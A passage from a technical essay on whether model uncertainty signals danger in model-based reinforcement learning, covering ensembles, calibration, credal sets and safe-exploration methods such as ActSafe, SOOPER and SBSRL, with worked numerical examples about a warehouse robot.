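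MOReL fails in the same way if its networks agree on a false prediction, because it then treats the state as known. 1R2R has no bad outcomes to emphasise if all its sampled next states are wrong in the same direction. Rigter also developed a robust variant, RAMBO, which trains the model itself to predict worse outcomes for actions outside the data. This protects the agent from unrecorded actions, but not from recorded actions whose consequences the data describe wrongly.

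The Wall dataset contains an error that disagreement between networks can fail to reveal. Networks trained on the same faulty positions can all learn to predict that an action moves the agent half as far as it really does. Training them on more recordings with the same fault would only make them agree more closely.

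## Whether a model's uncertainty shows where danger lies

A penalty on uncertain rollouts protects an agent only where its uncertainty estimate is high. Most planners get this estimate from a Gaussian process or an ensemble of neural networks, and both methods rely on assumptions about regions without data.

### How Gaussian processes and ensembles estimate uncertainty

A Gaussian process treats the unknown dynamics as a random draw from a distribution over functions. The designer chooses a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the function's values at two inputs. A common choice is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between the inputs. The length scale ℓ is roughly the distance over which the function can change substantially. After n observations, the variance of the prediction at x is

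k(x, x) − kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k.

Here K is the matrix of kernel values for all pairs of observed inputs, k is the vector of kernel values between x and each observed input, σ² is the variance of the measurement noise, and I is the identity matrix. With a single noise-free observation, the standard deviation is zero at the observed input, 0.47 at half a length scale away, 0.80 at one length scale and 0.99 at two, where the observation has almost no influence.

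The observed values do not appear in the formula, so for a fixed kernel the uncertainty depends on where the data lie and not on whether they were surprising. If the warehouse robot has driven on both sides of a wet patch much narrower than ℓ, the process will assign low uncertainty to the patch too. Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Uncertainty*, add that Gaussian processes suit only small data sets with few dimensions and smooth dynamics, which rules out much of robotics.

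Ensembles scale better. The designer trains several networks on the same data from different random starting weights, and each network predicts a mean and a variance. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, give the usual way to divide the variance of the combined prediction:

total variance = average of the members' variances + variance of the members' means.

In an ensemble, the average of the members' variances estimates the aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of their means, called disagreement, estimates the epistemic uncertainty. *JUCAL* (2026), a method for adjusting both estimates in classifiers, illustrates the difference with two extreme cases. The uncertainty is aleatoric if every network gives all the classes equal probability, and epistemic if each network is sure of a different class.

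If the warehouse robot's outcome is 1 for a crash and 0 for a safe trip, a model with crash probability p has variance p(1 − p). The five estimates of 0, 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.12 give an aleatoric variance of 0.0270 and an epistemic variance of 0.0021. Disagreement between the models makes up only 7% of the total variance, although their predictions range from no crashes to about one crash in eight trips.

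Disagreement also depends on how the networks were trained, as Young shows for a linear model. When the data do not determine a prediction, the ensemble members keep the differences between their random starting weights, so doubling the scale of those weights quadruples the reported epistemic variance even though the data are the same. Disagreement can also shrink to nearly nothing where training does determine the prediction, while real epistemic uncertainty remains.

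### Calibration

An uncertainty estimate is calibrated if errors are as large and as frequent as it implies. If a prediction is Gaussian, about 68% of real outcomes should fall within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two. Coverage is the share of outcomes that actually fall within such a range.

An uncertainty estimate can rank predictions correctly without being calibrated. If every standard deviation is ten times too small, the least reliable predictions still have the largest standard deviations. A correct ranking is enough for a planner that only has to choose the more familiar of two plans. MOPO's guarantee, however, requires a penalty at least as large as the model's error. If the estimates are too small by a constant factor, a designer can correct them by raising the penalty's weight λ, but this doesn't work if the factor varies from state to state.

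Calibration is an average, so it can hide failures in the cases that matter for safety. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 predictions concern ordinary driving and 10 concern near-collisions. If coverage is 68.7% for ordinary driving and zero for near-collisions, overall coverage is still the ideal 68%.

### Three claims about uncertainty

Arguments for cautious planning often merge three claims:

- Uncertainty marks one-step error: the estimate is high where the model mispredicts the next state.
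- Uncertainty marks rollout error: the estimates along a simulated trajectory reveal how far it has drifted from reality.
- Uncertainty marks danger: the estimate is high where the robot is likely to come to harm.

None of these claims implies the next. A rollout can drift into a state that resembles the training data, where one-step uncertainty is low even though the robot would never have reached that state. Even a large rollout error is harmless if nothing is nearby to hit. Premise 2 of the argument for cautious planning, that uncertainty is high where predictions are wrong, depends on the claims about one-step and rollout error. Premise 3, that a risk-averse objective turns uncertainty into avoidance of harm, also depends on a link between uncertainty and danger.

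### Early experiments in favour

Radic Webster and Flach (2021), in *Risk Sensitive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Uncertainty Guided Planning*, tested whether a planner would stay where its model had data. They trained an ensemble on random movements of a cart with a pole, after deleting every transition in which the pole leaned more than 6 degrees to one side. Their planner was Chua and colleagues' search with a new score:

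predicted reward − βω.

Here ω is the variance of the predicted states across rollouts, each of which uses a single network throughout. They divided this variance by its typical value at the same step, because predictions further ahead always vary more.

The ensemble's uncertainty was higher in the deleted region. With the penalty, the cart spent less time there and its results varied less across three runs, but it earned less reward. β controlled this trade-off. These results support the claim that disagreement marks unfamiliar states and show that a planner can use it. They don't show whether disagreement marks danger, because Radic Webster and Flach defined unsafe states as unknown ones, and the cart faced no hazard in the deleted region that it didn't face elsewhere.

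In Vlastelica and colleagues' experiment, the agent had to reach a platform by one of three bridges over lava. The longest had walls, a shorter one had none, and the shortest was exposed to random gusts of wind. The planner penalised aleatoric uncertainty but gave a bonus for epistemic uncertainty, so that the agent would seek out unfamiliar places during training. Chua and colleagues' planner, which has no such bonus, settled on the first route that worked and explored little else.

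Both planners then used the same model, trained on the broader data. Without the penalty, the agent sometimes tried the windy bridge and reached the goal in 58% of 50 runs. With the penalty, it reached the goal in up to 96%. Still higher penalties made the agent move so slowly that its reward fell.

The improvement came from avoiding randomness, after the agent had explored enough for its model to learn where the wind blew. The task also suited this approach, because the gusts blew only across a bridge over lava, so the least predictable place was also a deadly one. In a test with a four-legged robot, the same planner almost always kept out of a forbidden zone but lost some accuracy in reaching its targets. However, it had the zone's boundaries as an explicit constraint and used noisy copies of the true simulator instead of learned networks, so the test provides little evidence about whether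 a learned model's uncertainty is enough to identify a hazard.

### Correct ranking and the wrong size

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) measured how well disagreement tracks error in RWM-U, the robot-training system that uses a version of MOPO's penalty. The test used the released model of a four-legged robot and 20 separate trajectories of 400 steps each.

Over the first 100 steps, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the real error, where 1 would mean an identical order. Disagreement was also a better guide to the error than how many steps ahead the prediction was.

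The predicted standard deviation was too small even at one step, where only 16% of errors fell within one standard deviation. At 100 steps, only 4.6% did. To raise that share to 68%, Singh would have had to multiply the standard deviation by 6.6 at one step, 31 at 100 steps and 42 at 368 steps. Because this factor grows with the horizon, no single value of λ can correct for it.

Part of the shortfall arises because RWM-U averages the five members' predictions at every step and feeds that average back to all of them, so the disagreement at step 100 reflects only one step of divergence. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. The members also share 89% of their parameters, and errors from the shared part do not show up as disagreement. Ensembles of fully separate networks came closer, but even for one-step predictions, every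 ensemble Singh checked had larger errors than its disagreement implied.

The estimate of aleatoric uncertainty failed for a simpler reason. During training, the code draws a sample from the predicted distribution, which has mean μ and variance σ², and penalises its squared distance from the real value y. The expected penalty is

(μ − y)² + σ².

This loss is smallest when σ is zero, whatever the mean, so training pushes the network to predict no randomness. In a test with artificial data, its noise estimate was 1/22 of the true value. RWM-U's developers had taken their model's low noise estimate as a sign that the environment was nearly deterministic.

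Singh also tried a separate correction factor for each horizon, a technique close to conformal prediction. This restored the 68% coverage within one standard deviation, but at 100 steps only 84% of errors fell within two standard deviations instead of 95%. Errors beyond two standard deviations were about three times as common as the corrected estimate implied, and a planner that uses CVaR at 5% bases its decisions on these large errors. The correction worked less consistently on episodes that a model had not seen in training. Singh trained no policy, so the effect of these errors on a robot's behaviour is unknown.

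### Rollouts that drift back to familiar states

Disagreement grew too slowly in RWM-U as errors accumulated, and in some models that work from images it can fall. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found this in the recurrent state-space model, the latent model behind the widely used Dreamer agents. Dreamer trains its policy on long latent rollouts, without new images to correct them.

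Berger and colleagues trained the model on four simulated control tasks, with five runs of a million steps each. They added an ensemble of five networks that predicted the next latent state, and used the networks' disagreement as the uncertainty estimate. From each run they selected the ten starting states with the lowest uncertainty and the ten with the highest, and simulated 50 steps from each. To measure the real error, they decoded the robot's body position from the latent state and compared it with the position in the true simulator after the same actions.

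From familiar starting states, the uncertainty stayed low while the error grew. From unfamiliar ones, the uncertainty started high but quickly dropped to the same low level, while the error kept growing. But rollouts that received a new image at every step stayed accurate when they started from familiar states, and their error shrank when they started from unfamiliar ones.

The likely explanation is that the latent model pulls its predictions back towards states that were common in training. If the warehouse robot starts on a wet floor, which it never encountered in training, the model may be uncertain for a step or two and then predict that the robot is driving normally on a dry floor. The networks agree from then on, because dry floors were common in their training data, but the real robot is still sliding. A planner that stops its rollouts when uncertainty gets too high would have to stop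 in those first steps, since uncertainty would be too low to trigger the limit later.

The drift also made the predictions too optimistic, with systematically higher rewards in the uncorrected rollouts than in the true simulator for the same actions. Berger and colleagues suggest that the familiar states are mostly those that a successful policy visits, so a rollout that drifts towards them also drifts towards high rewards. A policy trained on such rollouts would learn that its mistakes correct themselves.

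A conventional ensemble that predicted body positions directly did not have this problem. Its rollouts from unfamiliar states became unstable, and its uncertainty rose along with the error. Frauenknecht is a lead author of both this study and the earlier work that uses uncertainty to decide when to stop a rollout, so the two results are better read as showing the limits of one method, which worked in low-dimensional states, than as contradicting each other.

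The evidence for the pull is weaker than the evidence that uncertainty and error diverge. It comes from two-dimensional plots of latent trajectories, which Berger and colleagues call observations and not definitive findings. They suspect that the pull comes from how the model learns its latent space and that better uncertainty estimates alone would not help, but they did not test this. In addition, the robot in these tasks earns reward at nearly every step and cannot come to lasting harm. The same question applies to uncertainty estimates for video models, which have far larger latent spaces.

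### Unfamiliar places and dangerous places

*Learning from World Feedback* tests the link between uncertainty and danger directly. A simulated robot had to cross a 10-by-10-metre arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. It received its own velocity, the direction of the goal and 32 distance readings from a laser scanner with a 5-metre range, but no information about how the obstacles moved. Touching an obstacle ended the episode.

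The first experiment compared four kinds of dynamics model, all trained on the same 200 episodes. Each was used with the same planner, which simulated 50 action sequences of ten steps and ranked them by how close they ended to the goal.

| Model | Prediction error after 10 steps | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent latent model | 0.72 | 12% |
| Ensemble of three networks | 0.90 | 38% |
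| Physics formula with a learned correction | 1.18 | 18% |
| Single learned network | 1.47 | 14% |

The worst model's prediction error was twice the best model's, but the three non-ensemble models earned statistically equivalent rewards. The ensemble predicted better than two of them but planned worse than all three. Increasing the single network's training set from 25 to 400 episodes cut its prediction error by a factor of 3.4 but lowered its collision rate only from 16% to 14%.

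*Learning from World Feedback* attributes this to what the robot could not observe. An obstacle's hidden movement distorts the predictions for all candidate plans in much the same way, and an error shared by every plan does not change how they rank. A more accurate model therefore improves a part of the prediction that was not affecting which plan the robot chose.

In the second experiment, the planner added λ times a risk estimate to the score it minimised. One version used the model's uncertainty as the risk estimate. A second used the smallest distance to any obstacle along the plan, and a third used the time until that distance became too short. For both distance-based estimates, the planner treated the obstacles as fixed at their currently sensed positions. The fourth version used a small network trained on about 50,000 recorded steps to predict whether the next step would end in a collision.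 Without any risk estimate, the robot collided in 26% of 200 episodes.

| Risk estimate | Collisions, λ = 1 | Collisions, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Model uncertainty | 30% | 34% |
| Learned collision predictor | 16% | 14% |
| Time to collision | 12% | 11% |
| Smallest distance to an obstacle | 4% | 1% |

Penalising uncertainty therefore made the robot less safe, while each of the other penalties made it safer. With 200 episodes, each of the higher rates is uncertain by about plus or minus six or seven percentage points. The rise from 26% to 34% is less than two standard errors if we treat the two sets of episodes as independent, so the evidence that the uncertainty penalty did harm is weaker than the evidence that it failed to help. The gap between 34% and 14% is too large to be due to chance.

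Across about 50,000 states that the robot visited, the correlation between ensemble disagreement and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.11. It was 0.21 near fixed obstacles and −0.06 near moving ones. Once the scanner had picked up an obstacle, the networks' predictions about it largely agreed. Their predictions differed more in open areas with few training examples, so the penalty steered the robot away from open floor and towards narrow gaps that the networks could predict well.

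Better calibration would not have solved this problem. All four models passed a standard calibration test, and even a perfectly calibrated estimate of the robot's future position contains no information about what the robot might hit.

The comparison does favour the other risk estimates. A collision in this task means getting too close to an obstacle, so a planner that penalises short distances is almost given the definition of the hazard. Similarly, in CARL's half-cheetah experiments, caution helped only when the agent was told which states were catastrophic. The collision predictor needs less prior knowledge, but it learned from recorded collisions. An agent that must avoid every crash would have to get such examples from a simulator or from other robots' accidents.

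The paper limits its claim to tasks where the agent sees only part of the situation and harm begins at a sharp boundary. It reports that with full observation and smooth dynamics, lower prediction error goes with better planning, and uncertainty penalties behave more sensibly. The mismatch disappeared when the task lacked any one of three difficult features: scanner-only observation, the hard collision penalty or the moving obstacles. Many robot workplaces have all three, but the experiment covers only one simulated arena and no camera images.

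### When every model makes the same mistake

Disagreement also fails to reveal danger when all the models make the same error. Suppose the five warehouse models all estimate the crash probability on the short route at 0, while the true probability is 0.1. No model predicts a loss, so the short route scores 10 on all six criteria discussed earlier, and the detour scores 6. Every planner takes the short route, whose true expected return is 10 − 110 × 0.1 = −1.

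This can happen without any fault in the training. If the true crash probability is 0.1, ten past runs will include no crash 35% of the time. *JUCAL* notes that ensemble members are not independent, because they all learn from the same data. If five networks are trained on the same ten safe runs, none of them sees a crash.

Some ensembles add variety by bootstrapping, or training each network on a random resample of the data, but resampling crash-free runs can't produce a crash. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) makes the same point about rewards: if an agent has only observed a reward of zero, resampling will never lead it to simulate any other reward.

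That paper's remedy is a prior, an assumption about what might happen where there are no data. One way to add one is to include a fixed random network in each member. Training adjusts the rest of the member so that the sum fits the data, but away from the data the fixed parts still differ, so the predictions do too. A follow-up, *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2022), found that such priors significantly improved ensembles' predictions. Bootstrapping helped further when the noise level varied greatly across inputs, but not when it was uniform and the priors were well tuned. For the robot, priors would help most on routes it has never driven. On the short route, training can still pull every member's prediction towards zero, because the crash-free runs took that route.

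More data would eventually reveal the crash risk on the short route, but other shared errors would remain. Jiménez and colleagues examine the errors that networks share because their training favours smooth functions. In an artificial example, all the networks in an ensemble missed a rapidly changing part of the true function. Their predictions agreed, so the epistemic estimate was low. The error appeared in the aleatoric estimate instead, because each network fitted its own errors as noise.

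In simplified form, the variance a network learns is the true noise variance plus the square of the network's bias. If the noise variance is 0.01 and all the networks are wrong by 0.3 in the same direction, each learns a variance of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10 and their disagreement is zero. A planner would still be cautious if it penalised total variance, but not if it penalised only disagreement. With RWM-U's training objective, even the inflated noise estimate would vanish.

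Jiménez and colleagues also measured how much uncertainty an ensemble misses because its members share a data set. They trained 200 networks, using ten random starts on each of 20 fresh samples of data, and compared the spread of these networks with that of an ordinary ensemble of ten. The ordinary ensemble captured the variation between random starts but not the variation between data sets. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds in safety-critical work and checking for bias separately on held-out data.

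Held-out data are no help if they contain the same fault, as they did in the Wall environment.

### A wider set of probabilities for rarely observed hazards

Counting observations can reveal ignorance that disagreement misses. Ten safe runs and a thousand safe runs both give an estimated crash probability of zero, but the estimate from ten runs is far less reliable. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference by replacing the single estimate with a credal set, a set of probability distributions that are plausible given the data.

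Their test resembles the choice between the robot's two routes. A simulated car could reach its target in 8 steps across three hazardous cells or in 26 steps by a safe detour. Each hazardous cell caused a crash with probability 0.1, so 27% of trips on the short route ended in a crash. The expected reward was 20.4 on the short route and 14 on the detour. The car had to plan from a fixed data set with 1,000 observations of each ordinary cell and only k of each hazardous cell.

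If a cell has produced no crash in k observations, the probability of that record is (1 − p)ᵏ for a crash probability p, compared with 1 for p = 0. Löhr and colleagues keep every p for which this ratio is at least 0.15. The largest plausible crash probability is then

1 − 0.15^(1/k),

which is 0.85 after one observation, 0.21 after eight and 0.09 after twenty.

The experiment compared three planners for values of k from 1 to 50. The planner that maximised expected reward under the single estimates usually took the short route and crashed on 27% of its trips. The planner that used CVaR at 10% with the same estimates also took the short route when the data contained no crash there, because the estimates then included no bad outcomes to weight. The planner that applied CVaR to the worst case in the credal set took the detour every time and never crashed.

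The credal set thus fixes the case where every model estimates a zero chance of a crash because nobody has recorded one yet. But some of the success may come from helpful assumptions in the set-up rather than from the method. The planner assumes a crash is possible in every cell, so no hazard is missing from the models. The threshold of 0.15 determines how quickly the planner becomes less cautious. After 19 crash-free observations of a hazardous cell, the set no longer contains the true crash probability of 0.1. The planner still avoided the route at that point because three such cells in a row looked dangerous enough.

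The detour also had to be sampled often enough for the planner to prefer it, as Löhr and colleagues acknowledge. Even after 1,000 safe observations, each of its cells has a largest plausible crash probability of 0.0019, which adds up to 4.6% over the whole detour. If the car had only eight safe observations of every cell on the map, the largest plausible crash probability by the same formula would be 81% on the short route and 99.7% on the detour, only because the detour has more cells.

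Counting visits is easy when states are separate cells, but a robot that moves through continuous space never visits exactly the same state twice, so someone has to decide which past states are similar enough to count. In experiments with images, Löhr and colleagues weight each training example by its similarity to the new one in a network's internal representation, which is much like choosing a Gaussian process's length scale. They say the results' sensitivity to this representation needs closer study.

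The driving test also lacked a short route that was unfamiliar but harmless, where permanent caution would have been a mistake. The warehouse robot example shows how long such caution could last. With the same threshold, a planner that takes the worst plausible expected return would need 52 crash-free runs on the short route before preferring it to the detour, or 1,043 with CVaR at 5%.

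## Exploring within safety limits while still learning

A planner that needs 52 crash-free runs on the short route before using it never gets them, because it always takes the detour. If the true crash probability is zero, the warehouse robot loses 4 points on every trip. Over 1,000 trips, that is 4,000 points, about as many as it would lose from 38 crashes.

Even if model E is right and the crash probability is 0.12, 52 trial runs of the short route would earn only 478 points less than the detour on average. But they would also cause about six crashes, and the people who work in the warehouse may not accept that many, however many points the trial might gain. A single score can't represent that limit, so most methods for safe exploration count harm separately from reward.

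### A budget for harm

A constrained Markov decision process gives the agent two numbers at each step: a reward, and a cost that measures harm and is never negative. The designer sets a budget d, and the agent looks for the policy π that

maximises J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

Here J_r is the expected total reward of an episode and J_c is its expected total cost. Many algorithms for this problem meet the budget only after learning has finished. Safe exploration requires J_c(π_n) ≤ d in every episode n, where π_n is the agent's policy in that episode, even though J_c depends on dynamics the agent is still learning.

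A budget above zero can leave room to learn, as premise 5 of the argument for cautious planning requires. Suppose a crash has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.02 per trip. Under model E, always taking the short route has an expected cost of 0.12, which exceeds the budget. If the robot takes the short route with probability q, its expected cost is 0.12q, so it can go that way on up to one trip in six and stay within the budget.

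This share grows as crash-free runs accumulate. Under the counting rule that Löhr and colleagues used, the largest plausible crash probability is 0.12 after 15 crash-free runs and just under 0.02 after 94. If it never crashed, the robot would need about 170 trips, 79 of them on the short route, to go from using that route one time in six to using it every time.

However, a limit on expected cost is weak protection. This budget allows an average of 20 crashes per 1,000 trips. A limit on expected cost also treats frequent small harm and rare severe harm alike if their averages are the same, so a budget of 15 units of damage per episode permits 1,500 units in one episode out of 100 if the others do no damage. A limit on CVaR is stricter. Limiting the average number of crashes in the worst 5% of trips to 0.02 would require a crash probability of at most 0.001. A hard limit, which the agent must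 respect at every step of every episode, would permit no crashes.

### How a safe region grows

Early work on learned models used a hard safety limit. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) defined safety as staying inside a policy's region of attraction, a set of states from which the system eventually returns to its goal without leaving the set. They found this region using a Lyapunov function, which works like height in a valley. If the system moves downhill from every state below a certain height, it cannot climb out and must end up at the bottom.

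With a learned model, the height after the next step is uncertain. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore accepted a region only if the height decreased from every state in it, even at the pessimistic end of the prediction. Their agent started with a policy that worked near the goal, collected data at states inside the region where the model was uncertain, and then changed the policy to enlarge the region. In simulation, it learned to balance an inverted pendulum without dropping it.

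Berkenkamp and colleagues note that this kind of learning is impossible in general without further assumptions. Data from inside the region must carry information about states outside it, so they assume a limit on how quickly the dynamics can change from one state to the next.

The vehicle with weak brakes shows how such a limit helps. It must stop within 11 m, and from 5 m/s it needs 2.8 m. Suppose an engineer knows that each additional metre per second lengthens the stopping distance by at most 2.5 m. Speeds up to about 8.3 m/s must then be safe, because the stopping distance would grow by at most 8.2 m, to 11 m. A test at 8.3 m/s gives a stopping distance of 7.6 m, which shows that 9.6 m/s is also safe, and a test at that speed shows that 9.9 m/s is safe. The test speeds approach 9.95 m/s, the highest speed from which the vehicle can stop in 11 m. The vehicle hits nothing during these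 tests, whereas the earlier planner drove at 10 m/s and collided.

The method depends entirely on the 2.5 m figure. If the engineer had assumed 1 m, the first test would have been at 13.2 m/s, and the vehicle needs 19.4 m to stop from that speed.

In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) prove that no method can expand its safe region without some continuity assumption of this sort. They study hard limits in deterministic environments. Their feasible zone is a set of state-action pairs from which every next state the model allows also lies in the zone. A more accurate model enlarges the zone, which in turn provides data to improve the model. Their algorithm alternates between the two until neither improves, and it broke no limits in tests on classic control tasks. Finding the best possible use of the data is NP-hard,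 so they approximate it.

### Pessimism about harm and optimism about learning

More recent methods such as ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL apply the same idea to cost budgets and random environments. They judge a policy's safety by the plausible models in which it does the most harm. They also use the set of plausible models to choose among safe policies, favouring those that lead to uncertain states.

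The agent needs this second element because the best policy may lie outside the set it can initially show to be safe. An agent that only maximises reward within that set may never collect the data that would enlarge it, because the most useful data can come from places where the predicted reward is low.

**ActSafe.** As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, separate exploring from earning reward:

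1. Start with a set of policies that are known to be safe.
2. Calculate the expected cost of other policies under the worst plausible model, and admit those that stay within the budget.
3. Ignoring reward, run the admitted policy whose predicted trajectory passes through the most model uncertainty.
4. Update the models with the new data, which allows more policies into the set, and repeat.
5. After a fixed number of episodes, switch to the admitted policy with the highest predicted reward.

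As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode stays within the budget and the final policy is close to the best one that the agent can reach by such expansion. The number of exploration episodes in their theorem grows at least with the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the number of episodes by at least 64. The agent does not try to earn reward during these episodes.

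**SOOPER.** The method that Wendl and colleagues published in January 2026 has no separate exploration phase. The agent has a bold policy, which it is still learning, and a conservative backup policy. At each step t, it takes the bold policy's action only if

cost so far + γᵗ × pessimistic future cost < d.

The future cost is what the agent would incur if it took the bold action now and then followed the backup policy. If the sum reaches the budget, the backup policy chooses the action instead.

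Suppose the budget is 10 and there is no discounting. The robot has incurred a cost of 4, and the pessimistic future cost of its next bold action is 5. The sum is 9, so the robot takes the action. This adds 0.5 to the cost so far, and the next bold action has a pessimistic future cost of 6. The sum is now 10.5, so the backup policy takes over. The robot can still stay within the budget because the previous check included the cost of following the backup policy from this point.

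The bold policy learns from simulated rollouts, where crashes do no harm. Each rollout ends as soon as the backup policy would take over, and the agent receives a pessimistic estimate of the backup policy's return from that point. It therefore learns to stay clear of the budget when doing so gives a higher return. A bonus for uncertain states encourages it to explore. When Wendl and colleagues removed the early endings, the agent continued to incur high costs on two tasks because its training no longer accounted for the interruptions.

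**SBSRL.** Vignola and colleagues published SBSRL in May 2026. It replaces both the backup policy and the exploration bonus with constraints:

1. Draw M models at random from the prior.
2. As data arrive, clip the predictions of each model to the current confidence bounds.
3. Look for the policy with the highest predicted reward whose expected cost stays below the budget, less a safety margin, in every one of the M models.
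4. Require the policy's predicted trajectory to contain at least a certain amount of uncertainty. If the best policy already does, this requirement changes nothing.
5. Stop exploring when no safe policy offers that much uncertainty.

The margin covers the difference between the real dynamics and the closest of the sampled models. The proof needs at least one sample to be close to the real dynamics everywhere, which takes

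M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ))).

Here δ is the permitted probability of failure, n is the number of state variables, B limits the complexity of the dynamics, and φ increases as the required match becomes closer. With δ = 0.05, n = 4 and B = 2, the formula gives about 8,900 models even if φ is zero. Vignola and colleagues used 30 in their experiments with Gaussian processes. They describe the formula as a conservative worst case and found that far fewer samples were enough in practice.

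They prove that the final policy is nearly optimal only among policies that can be reached from the starting ones through a continuous series of safe policies. Suppose the robot knows a safe path to the left of a pillar, and the best path runs to the right. Every path in between hits the pillar, so the proof doesn't cover the better path, however long the robot explores.

### What the guarantees assume

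| Assumption | Can an engineer check it? |
|---|---|
| The complexity of the real dynamics is below a known bound | Data can refute a bound that is too low but cannot confirm one |
| The uncertainty estimate covers the real dynamics at every state and action | Only on average, and only where data exist |
| At least one policy is safe from the start | Yes, but the test itself risks harm |
| The noise is Gaussian | Roughly, from the model's prediction errors |

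The complexity bound B depends on the kernel of the Gaussian process and limits how far and how sharply the real dynamics can depart from the prior model. Assuming a small B rules out a narrow wet patch between two dry measurements. No finite set of measurements can confirm this assumption, because a sharp change could always fit in the gaps between them.

For a Gaussian process, calibrated uncertainty follows from a correct B and kernel. For neural networks, calibration is a separate assumption, and none of the ensembles that Singh checked satisfied it. Testing average coverage would not be enough to verify this assumption, because the proofs require the bounds to hold everywhere at once.

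The assumption that the starting policy is safe is the easiest to test. To show with 95% confidence that a policy's crash probability is below 0.02, an engineer would need 149 runs without a crash. SOOPER, by Wendl and colleagues, also requires a limit on the backup policy's expected cost from every state, including states that only the bold policy would reach. A backup policy that always drives slowly might complete 149 runs without a crash and still be unable to save a car already heading for an obstacle at full speed.

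Gaussian noise seems to matter least. When Wendl and colleagues added uniform random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions that ranged from −1 to 1, SOOPER stayed within its budget on all the tasks and lost little performance.

The versions that use neural networks go beyond what the theorems cover. ActSafe's version for camera images doesn't search for the worst plausible model. It adds λ times the disagreement among its networks to the cost, and As and colleagues set λ by hand. SOOPER's practical version uses the same kind of penalty, for which its theorem specifies

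λ = C · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √n)β/σ,

where C is a bound on the cost per step and the kernel, β scales the confidence bounds, and σ is the size of the noise. With C = 1, γ = 0.99, n = 4, β = 2 and σ = 0.1, λ is about 5,900. A model uncertainty of only 0.001 would then add 5.9 to the cost of a step whose real cost is at most 1, and the agent would hardly ever depart from its backup policy. A smaller λ makes learning practical, but the proof no longer applies.

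The image version of ActSafe also uses the recurrent latent model in which Berger and colleagues found that disagreement can fall while the error keeps growing. Vignola and colleagues call the neural-network version of SBSRL a heuristic that "does not inherit the GP theorems", and it checks the budget in only five networks. Even in their main experiments with Gaussian processes, they sampled each transition independently, which their theorem doesn't cover, although two other sampling methods gave nearly the same results.

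### What happened in the experiments

The experiments with Gaussian processes are closest to the theory. As and colleagues let agents explore a simulated pendulum for ten episodes and then tested whether they could swing it upright. The cost measured how far the pendulum's speed exceeded a limit, and the budget was zero. ActSafe incurred no cost, but a version that planned with only the average model did, and so did OPAX, which explores without regard to safety. Because of its caution, ActSafe earned a lower reward than either of them. In Vignola and colleagues' tests on a pendulum and a cart with a pole, SBSRL stayed within the budget in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. A version that applied the budget only to the average model exceeded the budget on both tasks.

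The experiments with neural networks involved harder tasks, and all of them gave the agent some knowledge in advance:

| Method and task | Knowledge supplied in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ActSafe, navigation from camera images | 200,000 steps with no penalty for harm | Far fewer violations than three other methods, one of which earned slightly more reward |
| SOOPER, five simulated tasks | A cautious policy trained with different physics | Within budget on all five, and no other method that stayed within budget earned clearly more |
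| SOOPER, real race car | A cautious policy trained in a physics simulator | Within budget, with about twice the starting policy's reward |
| SBSRL, five simulated tasks | Recorded data from a possibly unsafe policy | Within budget in every episode, with more reward than SOOPER |
| SBSRL, real race car | 25,000 recorded steps of real driving | Within budget, with more reward than the starting policy |

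The race car was a remote-controlled model that received 60 commands a second and had to reach a goal behind a row of tyres. The cost depended on the kinetic energy of any collision. Wendl and colleagues repeated their experiment with five random seeds, and Vignola and colleagues ran 75 episodes with each of three seeds. These are the strongest results for the approach, because a real car does not satisfy the theorems' assumptions exactly. But they involve only one small car, one layout and obstacles that a collision hardly damages.

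An agent can also stay within budget without avoiding every hazard. On the real car, Vignola and colleagues set the budget at 15 so that light contact with the tyres was acceptable. ActSafe's navigation tasks had a budget of 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. They come from Safety-Gym, a standard benchmark in which a robot typically incurs a cost of 1 for each step in a hazard zone or in contact with a fragile object. An agent that spent 25 steps of every episode in a hazard zone would therefore count as safe. The reported costs in simulation are also averages, over 50 episodes for ActSafe and 128 for SOOPER, which can hide a single very harmful episode.

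ActSafe's results depended on its optimiser as well as its pessimistic cost estimates. It used a log-barrier method, which penalises policies more steeply as they approach the budget. When As and colleagues replaced this with an augmented Lagrangian, which can overshoot a limit before correcting the violation, the agent no longer stayed within the budget throughout learning. A pessimistic estimate doesn't protect an agent if the optimiser returns a policy whose estimated cost exceeds the budget.

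Caution did not always slow learning. On a cart-pole task where reward was rare, ActSafe learned to swing up the pole after a million steps of exploration. OPAX failed after a million steps and succeeded after 1.25 million. The safety limit confined ActSafe to a smaller region, so it found the rewarding states sooner, according to As and colleagues. The limit would not help if the rewards lay outside the region the agent can show to be safe.

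### Prior knowledge or risk aversion

An agent's safety in the first episode depends entirely on its prior knowledge. Pessimism can rule out unsafe policies but cannot make any policy safe, and if the set of plausible models were wide enough, it would rule out every policy. The experiments help show how much pessimism contributes in later episodes.

Zhang and colleagues compared CARL, the 2020 method that learned caution in practice environments, with a planner that had the same practice but no caution. When the new pole or car was within the range of sizes seen in practice, prior experience was enough for the planner without caution to earn high rewards with few catastrophes. CARL's catastrophe penalty slightly reduced the reward in these cases.

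The penalty helped when the new environment was less familiar. With the same model, a car 0.15 units wide clipped the corner without the penalty and completed the turn with it. In another task, a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom had to rotate two balls in its palm. With the penalty, it dropped them less often at all six ball sizes, five of which were outside the practice range. CARL's other form of caution, which averages the worse half of the predicted rewards, made the hand drop the balls more often than no caution did, although it raised returns in tests with the longest poles.

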